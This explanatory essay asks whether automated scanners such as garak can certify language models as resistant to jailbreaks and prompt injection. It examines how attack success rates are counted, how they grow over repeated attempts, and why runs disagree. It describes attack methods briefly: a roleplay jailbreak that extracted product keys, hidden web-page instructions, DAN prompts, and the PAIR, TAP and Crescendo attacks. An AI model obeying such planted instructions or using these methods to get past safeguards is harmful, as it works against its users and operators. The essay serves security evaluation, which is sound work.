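# Whether automated scanners can certify AI models as resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection

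## Scanners, their verdicts and what certification would mean

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to whatever text it receives, called the prompt. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and office tools on these models, and they train or instruct the models to refuse some requests and keep to certain tasks. People can often get round these limits with a cleverly worded input. Since about 2023, security teams have had automated tools, called scanners, that try many such inputs against a model and count how many work. Some scans come back clean, but whether a clean scan can certify that the model resists attack depends a good deal on how the scanner reaches its result and what certification means.

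### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a fairly harmless case that made the news in 2023, people asked a chatbot to play their late grandmother, who they said used to read them Windows product keys at bedtime, and it recited some. NVIDIA's free scanner, garak, includes a test for this trick.

Prompt injection makes a model act against its user or operator through instructions placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an online pancake recipe. The page's author has added white text on a white background instructing any AI system to praise one brand of flour, and the assistant praises that brand in its summary.

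In the grandmother case the attacker is the user, who knows what is going on and wants the result. In the pancake case the attacker is a third party whom the user never meets, and the user is harmed. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software security foundation, makes the same distinction, which changes how one tests. A tester tries a jailbreak by typing the hostile text where a user would type, but tries an injection by planting the text in a document or a search result and letting the system fetch it. OWASP notes that this may require a dedicated testing interface, so that the planted text passes through the same filters as real outside material. Evidence that an injection worked may also be outside the reply, for instance in an email that the assistant sent to a stranger.

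People in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. OWASP lists jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt-injection test, and *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's scanner, describes a test for "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the overriding instruction. A report that says "prompt injection: pass" may therefore cover only instructions typed by users, and a buyer worried about instructions hidden in web pages should check which kind was tested.

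### From one prompt to a verdict

A scanner is a tool that automatically sends hostile prompts to a target, labels the responses and reports a result. The target can be a bare model or a model together with its filters, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation). In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) examined four scanners and found that all of them use a set of attackers, each paired with an evaluator that judges its results.

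The scanner garak attacks a model with probes. Each probe is a set of prompts, or a prompt generator, that tests for one kind of weakness. A detector then labels each response as a successful or failed attack. Some detectors follow a fixed rule, such as a search for certain words, and others are classifiers trained for the task. A detector can also be a judge, which is a general language model instructed to do the labelling.

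Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending out packets and analysing what comes back. By default, garak runs every active probe in its collection, but the operator can choose to run only some, such as the "DAN" family, an old set of jailbreaks that tell a model it can "do anything now". Garak connects to the target the operator names, and the probe sends its prompt. If the target accepts a system prompt, garak sends one too. This is the placeholder "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt" unless the operator or the probe supplies another.

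The target model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak sends each prompt five times by default. (The tool's introductory page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, gives the number as ten.) In garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, an "attempt" can hold all the responses to a prompt. For simplicity, an attempt here means one prompt sent once, together with its response, so the DAN prompt has produced five attempts.

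Each probe lists a primary detector and sometimes others, but garak runs only the primary one by default. For DAN prompts, the detector searches the response for strings such as "DAN" or "Developer Mode". Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives two sample responses. One opens with the marker "[DAN]" and an offer to help, which counts as a hit, and the other is an ordinary refusal without the marker, which counts as a pass. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a separate piece of code, the evaluator, compares it with a threshold. By default, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or more is a hit. The threshold hardly matters for a string search, because the string is either present or absent, but it matters more for a classifier that returns, say, 0.48.

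garak then totals the labels and prints a row for each pairing of probe and detector. One hit is enough to mark the row FAIL, with the failure rate next to it. A clean row might read 840/840, which at ten responses per prompt represents 84 different prompts. The report also gathers probes into groups and by default gives each group the score of its worst member, because the maintainers think averages hide too much. Results are also converted into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). According to garak's *Reporting*, one grade is for the target's own pass rate and another is for how that rate compares with those of other recently tested models and systems. A target can get a good comparative grade because it is strong or because the others were weak.

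Other scanners arrange the same parts differently. With Microsoft's *PyRIT*, testers assemble their own tests from prompts, attacks, converters that reword or reformat a prompt, and scorers. In a multi-turn attack, a second model can exchange messages with the target until the attack succeeds or meets a stopping rule. In promptfoo, plugins generate malicious inputs for the user's own application and strategies wrap those inputs in an attack pattern, according to Promptfoo's *Getting started*. A judge then grades the results. The default judge is gpt-5 in the early-2026 edition of Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*.

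### Three things that go by the name of certification

In machine-learning research, a certificate is usually a mathematical proof that no attack in a defined class succeeds, or that its chance of success stays below a bound. For instance, one might prove that a filter will still block a certain request whatever twenty characters an attacker adds to the end. The proof covers all such additions without anyone having to test each one, but it doesn't cover any other attack, such as rewriting the request from the beginning.

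Buyers and regulators more often have in mind an attestation, a statement by a testing or certifying body that a product or process met stated requirements. Its value depends on those requirements and on the body's competence and independence. Because an attestation can cover a process alone, a company could earn one for how it manages risk without anyone having attacked its model.

A tool's "pass" is the output of a scanner under particular settings. Only the person who ran the tool vouches for it, and that person chose the settings. Promptfoo lets users write instructions for the judge that take priority over its default criteria; in one of its examples, a financial assistant passes if it discusses funds by name and fails only if it gives specific investment advice. Red Hat (2026) describes an evaluation service, EvalHub, in which users decide how much weight each benchmark gets and what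 score counts as passing. There is a decent reason for this freedom. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model can only fail relative to a policy. On this view, if nobody has ruled out a kind of output, producing it is not a security failure, however unpleasant the text. But because users choose the criteria, two passes from the same tool may have very little in common.

When a vendor says a model is certified against jailbreaks, the customer will presumably take this as an attestation of resistance, and may even take it as a proof. The vendor may have only a pass from a scanner. That would be harmless if the pass were good evidence of resistance, so the question is whether it can support such an attestation.

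### Who wants such a verdict

Developers, buyers and auditors would all like a scan to certify a model. Developers want a check that runs before each release and blocks the release if the score falls short, which is what thresholds like those in EvalHub are for. Buyers want to compare products that they cannot attack themselves. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often read the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that a detector labels successful, as a measure of how secure a system is, and that the figure influences which model they pick and whether they deploy it. Auditors need a record that they can file and someone else can check, and a garak run leaves a log of prompts, responses and detector results. The alternative is a red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but Derczynski and colleagues describe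 much red-team work as ad hoc and hard to replicate.

Scanners also have the advantage of scale. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, says that automated testing covers more of the possible risks and helps estimate how likely a given failure is. A tester who tries a prompt by hand two or three times can't learn much about a failure that occurs once in two hundred attempts.

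The people who build scanners are more cautious about verdicts than the people who want them. Derczynski and colleagues wrote that garak "cannot offer comprehensive answers regarding model security", and they thought it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark. The tool has since gained a single-number score, from 1.0 to 5.0. In *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, garak's maintainers recommend the score for when a single number is absolutely necessary, and call relying on it instead of the full report a security risk "without exceptions". Microsoft (2025), launching an automated red-teaming service, described a continuous practice, "not a one-time checkbox". These warnings deserve some weight because they come from people who know how the tools work, but they don't settle much by themselves. A maker has every reason to avoid promising that a product is safe, and would probably write the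 same warnings about a tool that worked well.

### What would have to be true

A clean scan means that on a certain day, with certain settings, a detector labelled none of the target's responses as a successful attack. A certificate of resistance is a claim that the product people end up using will withstand the attacks it faces. Getting from the scan result to that claim requires four things.

1. A second run would agree. The target's responses vary from try to try, so a clean result may be luck. This is why OWASP tells testers to run their tests several times.
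2. The labels are right. If the detector misses successful attacks, a scan can come back clean from a model that gave way again and again. Erez and colleagues kept the attacks and responses fixed, changed only the detector, and got different success rates.
3. The attacks tried stand for those that will come. A scanner sends a finite stock of prompts, while attackers are free to write new ones. Derczynski and colleagues call the weaknesses of language models an open class, and hold that nobody can know the full set even for a single model.
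4. The thing tested is the thing deployed. OWASP advises testing through the same interface as the real product, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions. A scan of a bare model with garak's placeholder system prompt is a scan of something that no customer will use.

None of these can substitute for another. A scan with accurate labels and a wide range of attacks, run on the right product, might still come back clean by chance. A scan can also give the same result a hundred times because its detector makes the same mistake each time.

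A scan that finds a weakness is much easier to trust than one that finds none. If one attack succeeded against the real product, the product has a hole, even if the attack was unusual or a second run would have missed it, since an attacker can also keep trying. The only things to check are whether the attack was correctly labelled a success and whether the target was the real product. One can therefore think scanners very useful for finding weaknesses, as their builders plainly do, and still doubt that they can certify the absence of any.

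How strictly the four conditions have to hold depends on what the certificate claims. An unqualified claim that a model is "resistant to jailbreaks" requires them to hold almost completely. A claim that fewer than one in a thousand attempts of certain listed kinds will succeed against a specific version requires less, particularly because the attacks tested only have to represent the listed kinds. The narrower claim must still specify what the one in a thousand is a fraction of.

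## What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a scanner tests a model against four attack goals, which are things an attacker wants, such as the text of a phishing email. It tries each goal once in each of the same five wordings, for twenty attempts in total. Goal A succeeds in all five wordings, goal B only in the second, goal C only in the fourth, and goal D in none. A report could give any of the following as the "attack success rate".

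| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of all attempts | 7 of 20, or 35% |
| Goals reached with the best single wording | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Goals reached with at least one wording | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Goals reached with every wording | 1 of 4, or 25% |

All of these counts, or similar ones, are used in practice. The failure rate in a row of a garak report is a share of attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compared the second count with the third, using attacks that come in many variants. The share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single variant.

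By contrast, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak prompt as successful only if a judge repeatedly assessed it and returned "harmful" every time. Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 points. They think lucky successes inflate the usual figures. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to measure how dependable an attack is, but a model's defenders also have to worry about lucky successes, because an attacker may need only one.

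### One try and many tries

The two rates that matter most for a certificate are the one-shot rate, which is the share of attack goals reached when each is tried once, and the one-in-K rate, which is the share reached at least once in K attempts. If every goal gets the same number of attempts, the share of attempts that succeed estimates the one-shot rate. A row of garak results is therefore closer to a one-shot rate than to a one-in-K rate, even though garak sends each prompt several times.

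For a single goal, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The increase comes from repetition alone, since the attack doesn't improve. These figures no longer apply if the attacker learns from each refusal and changes the prompt. Such an attacker may well succeed sooner.

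The formula applies to one goal at a time and gives wrong results for an average over many goals. Suppose two models both have a one-shot rate of 1%. On the first, every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal. On the second, attempts always succeed for 1% of goals and never for the rest. A scan that tries each goal once can't distinguish the two models. After 100 attempts per goal, an attacker has reached about 63% of the goals on the first model but only 1% on the second.

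These are the two extremes. For any model with a one-shot rate of 1%, the one-in-100 rate lies between 1% and 63%, and it is lower the more the goals differ in difficulty. This is because 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens out as p grows, so further attempts add little for a goal that is already easy. The second model isn't simply the safer of the two, because anyone who wants one of its few open goals gets it on the first try, although its developer has a short list of things to fix.

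Real models fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan of that model, which Anthropic has since superseded. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every case had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. So the cases must have differed a good deal, and in more than a third of them all hundred attempts failed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives much lower figures for the newer Claude Opus 5, 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. Even for this model, quoting the first figure instead of the second makes it look ten times as resistant.

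Which figure to use depends on the attacker. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can keep making attempts unless the operator notices and closes the account, so the risk is the rate of at least one success in K attempts, where K is the number the operator allows. For someone who plants an injection in a web page, the one-shot rate is the useful figure, because the attacker may get only one try at each assistant but may reach many of them, and doesn't care which ones obey. If ten thousand assistants read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying the injection, about twenty will obey.

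Not all developers publish both rates. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one injection benchmark, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5. Google published no injection benchmark results for its Gemini 3 models. As the two models above show, a buyer can't work out from a single score how often at least one of 100 attempts would succeed.

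### Predicting the rate at a thousand attempts

Running 1,000 attempts on every goal is slow and expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. It tested 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks on two fairly old models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

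The obvious method, which puts each goal's success rate over the 100 attempts into the formula as p and averages the results, missed the true figure by 12 percentage points on average and nearly always underestimated it. If a goal never succeeded in 100 attempts, its p is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. But a goal with a true 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt will usually fail all 100 times, and it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

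Feng and colleagues instead treated the goals' values of p as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, their model gives

one-in-N rate ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. Put another way, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of goals still standing by the same factor. With α at 0.4, that factor is about 0.4. If 60% of goals have fallen after 100 attempts, 40% are left, and after 1,000 attempts only about 16% are. The value of α depends on how many goals have a p very close to zero. When there are many of them, α is small and the climb is slow.

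The new method cut the average error to 1.7 percentage points. In one case, attacks that randomly changed letters and capitals were tried against GPT-4.1-mini, and the true rate of at least one success in 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The obvious method predicted 77.2%, and the new one predicted 89.4%.

The result is good, but it depends on the choice of curve. A Beta distribution puts no probability mass at exactly zero, so under this model every goal eventually succeeds and the predicted rate always climbs towards 100%. That rules out a model like the second one above, where 99% of goals never succeed. The fit is also specific to one set of goals, one attack, one target and one detector, as Feng and colleagues point out, and changing the goals may change α.

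Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random text changes did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attack generator, on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Two targets could change places in the same way, so a ranking of products by their one-attempt success rates may not hold for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### What the rate is an estimate of

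*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes these problems in terms from statistics and social science. A clinical trial reports the survival rate among its own patients, which doctors use to estimate the rate among patients in general. Likewise, a scan reports the attack success rate for the particular prompts it sent, and people read it as an estimate of something wider. They have to know what that wider quantity is before they can judge how good the estimate is.

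They define it with what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

1. The success criterion is an exact rule for which responses to which requests count as undesirable. A detector only approximates this rule, and its mistakes shift the measured rate.
2. The goal distribution describes what attackers ask for and how often. The scanner's list of goals is supposed to be a sample from it.
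3. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, can change and can spend, for instance whether the attack was tuned on the target itself or carried over from another model.

Researchers also have to choose how to combine several attempts at a goal into one success or failure, and the one-shot and one-in-K rates differ in this choice. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that, despite the name, published attack success rates are usually the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. A researcher can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts per goal.

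What a success rate means depends on the goal distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier evaluation, which its makers had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list may show little more than that the model answers ordinary questions. They also criticize comparisons between categories, because nobody has matched the lists for difficulty. If a model scores worse on hate speech than on adult content, the hate speech requests may simply have been harder to refuse. The same caution would apply to any scan report that lists rates for different families of probes side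 by side.

### The same prompt, asked again

Their clearest example of mismatched counting comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Generation exploitation leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Greedy coordinate gradient searches for a string of characters to add to the end of the request. The first had a success rate of 89% and the second 31%.

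But the first attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request (eight samples at each of 49 settings), while the second had only one, produced with the string that the search ended on. By the formula above, a goal with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The comparison set the rate of at least one success in 392 attempts against the rate of success in a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second attack's search took 500 steps, but those steps gave it no extra chances to count a success.

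They then ran the settings again with 49 samples at each one. The setting that mattered was temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% at nearly every setting, but the one-in-49 rate rose with temperature. Many goals became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. This left the average about the same but let repeated attempts succeed on far more goals. Changing the temperature of a single real model thus produced a milder version of the difference between the two invented models.

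In a further test, they sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to the smaller Llama 2 7B, fifty times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier evaluation had tried 17 jailbreak methods on this model, with around fifty attempts per goal. Its best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different detectors, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and a temperature of 2.0 is far above what products normally use. Results from 2023 models are also weak evidence of how today's would fare. But for any model, a rate that counts at least one success in fifty attempts needs a baseline that gives the plain request fifty attempts too. Otherwise, we can't tell how much of the rate is due to the jailbreak.

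Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and none of their three detectors found a success. When they asked each one 100 times in the same words, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by a keyword search, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a judge. One of the researchers read the responses and put the share at roughly 42%.

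The spread between detectors is a separate problem, but even the lowest figure is well above zero. A scan that sent each request once would have found no successful attacks, which is not surprising. If each of the fifty requests had a 0.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about half would succeed within 100 attempts, but a single pass through all fifty would find nothing about 70% of the time.

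The same study shows that changing the attack budget can reverse a ranking. On another small model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per goal and DeepInception had one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each at most five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also removed four of the rewriting attack's five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change in results. They ran the experiment once, on 50 goals, and claim no statistical significance for the differences. The result is weak evidence about which attack is better, but decent evidence that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

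### From a rate to a pass

Deciding whether a model passes requires a threshold for its attack success rate. If a buyer requires that fewer than 1% of injections succeed, Claude Opus 5 passes on the one-attempt figure above and fails on the fifteen-attempt figure, so the threshold has to specify the number of attempts. It should also depend on how much harm a successful attack could do, which the success rate doesn't measure. A 1% rate might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a rude reply, but much too high if the assistant can send money.

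The strictness of a rule that allows no successes depends on how many attempts the scanner makes, so someone still has to choose how strict the test is. In garak, one successful attempt fails a row. If attacks succeed on one attempt in a thousand, a row of 84 attempts has about an 8% chance of failing, and a row of 840 has about a 57% chance. An operator can therefore improve the odds of passing by making fewer attempts.

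A scanner can also judge a target's score by comparing it with the scores of other models. Garak's *Calibration* describes how the tool's maintainers run the probes on a "bag" of recent models of various sizes. They include no more than two from any provider and prefer models with public weights because those are the easiest to test. For each probe and detector pair, they calculate the mean pass rate and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' pass rates vary around the mean. The target's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its pass rate is above or below that mean. A Z-score above +1 counts as much better than average.

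Suppose the models in the bag pass an average of 40% of attempts on a probe, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the target passes 61%. The target then has a Z-score of +1.4 but still fails 39% of attempts. Garak's maintainers warn of this case and of the reverse, where a target with a high pass rate gets a poor Z-score because the other models did even better. A Z-score can help a buyer choose the least bad of several products. It can't support a claim of resistance, because it would stay the same if every model, including the target, became weaker by the same number of points.

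garak's single overall score for a run partly guards against this. For each row, it uses the lower of the pass-rate and Z-score grades, so a model with a bad pass rate can't earn a good grade by outperforming weak models. The maintainers set the grade boundaries from experience. garak then combines the grades with a harmonic mean, which low grades pull down more than they would an ordinary average. Three 5s and a 1 come to 2.5 instead of 4. Only two groups of probes count toward the score, and the more important one gets twice the weight of the other.

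These choices are sensible for a tool meant to draw attention to failures, but the resulting score is no longer a proportion, so readers can't tell from a 3.5 how often an attack works. The maintainers also expect the same target to score worse under later versions of garak, and they advise comparing scores only within one version and configuration.

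## Whether a second run gives the same verdict

A vendor who scans a chatbot twice with the same scanner version, prompts and settings may get a pass and then a fail. Repeatability is agreement between such runs, while reproducibility is agreement between scans by different teams or tools that are supposed to measure the same thing, such as when a customer's auditor tests the chatbot with another scanner.

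Reproducibility is harder to achieve than repeatability, and two teams are unlikely to agree if neither can repeat its own result. Everything that makes one team's results vary also affects a comparison between teams, and the teams may also use different prompts, numbers of attempts and detectors. A difference in detectors alone can be enough to make results disagree. Erez and colleagues found high disagreement between detectors in 22 of garak's 25 attack categories.

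### The target's own randomness

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every option and the software draws one at random, favouring the likeliest options more strongly at lower temperatures. The random number generator behind these draws starts from a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds can differ from the first word, so that one starts with "Sorry" and refuses while the other starts with "Sure" and answers.

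Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often changing the temperature or random seed changes the outcome. He put 876 plainly harmful requests to four fairly small open models, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had a judge sort the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 settings. When only the seed changed, at a temperature of 1.0, 13% to 24% did.

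Some of these changes were only between refusing and hedging, and a scanner that records just hits and passes would register fewer of them. Across the four models, an average of 25% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme, compared with 18% if partial answers counted as compliance and 11% if they counted as refusals. Stability also varied widely with the subject of the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, nearly nine in ten copyright requests were unstable, which Larsen defined as fewer than 16 of 20 responses sharing a label, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A scan's repeatability therefore depends partly on which probes the operator selects.

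Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, because on Llama 3.1 8B the majority label from three matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. That is sensible for learning what a model usually does, but a certificate of resistance also has to cover what the model does occasionally. If a model refuses a request 16 times out of 20 and complies the other four, its majority label is "refuse", but an attacker who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting an answer.

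The percentages may not hold for larger models or for jailbreak prompts, neither of which Larsen tested. Flips partly cancel out in an average, since the success rate stays the same if ten requests flip to compliance and ten others flip to refusal, but they don't under a rule that fails the target for a single success.

### What remains at temperature zero

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York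 City".

A model can give different replies to the same prompt because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too.

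The engineers rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies then came out identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that makers of serving software have begun to adopt such kernels. However, *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed them could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why deterministic operation is largely confined to debugging and verification.

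A tester who reaches the target through a commercial API, an interface for sending requests between programs, can't choose the kernels anyway. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models through an API, ten times each at temperature 0. Replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Differences in hardware also make scans harder to reproduce. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, its accuracy did not vary. Kernels that give the same results at any batch size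 don't solve this problem, because those results still depend on the chip's design (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). A scan could therefore give the same verdict every time on a vendor's machines but a different one on an auditor's.

For refusals, the batch effect on its own looks small. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found that changing the batch size changed 0.51% of safety labels, compared with 0.14% of labels on tests of ability. When the researchers read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The others were artefacts of automatic scoring, such as a reworded refusal being labelled differently. One likely reason for the small effect is that most refusals aren't borderline. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise hardly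 affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Larsen's figures at temperature 0 are higher, at 5% to 12% of requests, but they count any change among five responses and include the judge's inconsistency.

Small differences between runs can grow more in long tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, 113 of 980 programming tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0 under the same conditions. The tasks were not attacks, but an injection test on an agent can also take many steps. Timing also matters for agents that operate a web browser. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) explains that network delays shift when each screenshot is taken relative to when the planted text appears, and that some models don't support temperature 0.

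### Attacks that a model writes

A scanner that sends a fixed list of prompts and labels the responses by fixed rules adds no randomness of its own. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) ran a scanner ten times against each of four static targets, and the number of findings in each category never changed. It warns that the counts should vary once the targets are real language models or a model rewords the prompts.

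Many scanners use a model to write or reword their attacks, so two runs with the same settings may send different prompts. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested an automated search on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The search returns to earlier states of an interaction and varies the attack from there. Over five seeds, the number of findings per configuration ranged from 0 to 16. An operator who ran only a seed that found nothing would have reported a clean scan. The average stabilized after three or four seeds, although that number applies only to this setup.

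Using new prompts on every run helps find weaknesses, because a developer who scans weekly covers more attacks over time. But if one week's scan is clean and the next week's is not, the target may be unchanged.

### The judge's randomness

A judge is also a language model, and it may label the same response differently on two occasions. Larsen examined pairs of identical responses and found that his judge gave the two different labels in 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, had a judge score the same outputs three times and found that the average scores barely changed. Both results can be true, because changes in individual scores may go in both directions and cancel out in the average.

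Monteuuis and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm studied how a judge's randomness affects the success rate. They used four attacks. Best-of-N randomly changes a prompt until one version works, PAIR and TAP use a second model to rewrite the prompt, and Crescendo builds up to the request over several turns. The targets were five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the judges were two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's model for recognising harmful text.

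Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The rate didn't fall when the judge's temperature was 0, so the paper attributes the whole drop to the judge's randomness.

The study is small, but its exact size is unclear. Its results section mentions ten prompts, while an appendix gives 1,000. Ten seems more likely, because the main rates are multiples of two points, as they would be with ten prompts and five seeds each. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of judge temperature. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate for a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to its results, the same change lowers the rate by up to 54 points, with Crescendo falling from 86% to 32% under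 the ten-verdict rule. The second version makes more sense, because if a judge always labels a response harmful at temperature 0, adding randomness can only make ten harmful verdicts in a row less likely.

Counting only jailbreaks that succeed on every attempt suits an attacker who wants a reliable method, but a certificate needs the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all K succeed is p^K, which falls as K grows, while the probability of at least one success rises. With p at 50% and K at 10, these probabilities are about 0.1% and 99.9%, so a product that fails half the time looks almost invulnerable if only jailbreaks that succeed every time are counted.

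The ten-verdict rule guards against a judge that occasionally labels a harmless response harmful, but it also rejects real successes. If a judge detects a given success nine times in ten, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of several verdicts is better because it reduces both kinds of error.

### Changes behind the API

Two scans may also disagree because the target has changed. A company that offers a model through an API can change the model, its system prompt or its filters without announcing it, while the customer's scanner keeps sending prompts to the same address and model name.

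A model's name alone doesn't determine its behaviour, even when its weights are public. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open model has performed differently at different hosting companies. Possible reasons include the template the host wraps around each prompt and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The researchers also found occasional differences across thousands of replies when they sent fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's API.

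If a product passes in March and fails in April, the tester can't tell from the two verdicts whether the product got worse or passed in March by luck. An update to the product is a good reason for a certificate to expire, but the certificate holder has to know that the update happened.

### How often two scans disagree

Two scans can give conflicting verdicts by chance, even if the target never changes and the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose a scan makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The scan comes back clean with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366. The probability that one of two such scans is clean and the other isn't is 2 × 0.366 × 0.634, or about 46%, close to the 50% chance that two coin flips disagree.

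| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts come back clean | Chance that two such scans disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% | 46% |
| 2% | 13% | 23% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1% |

Two scans usually agree on a very weak target, because they nearly always find something, and on a strong one, because they usually find nothing. Agreement that a target is strong is weak evidence that it resists attack. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, both scans find nothing 82% of the time, yet an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through.

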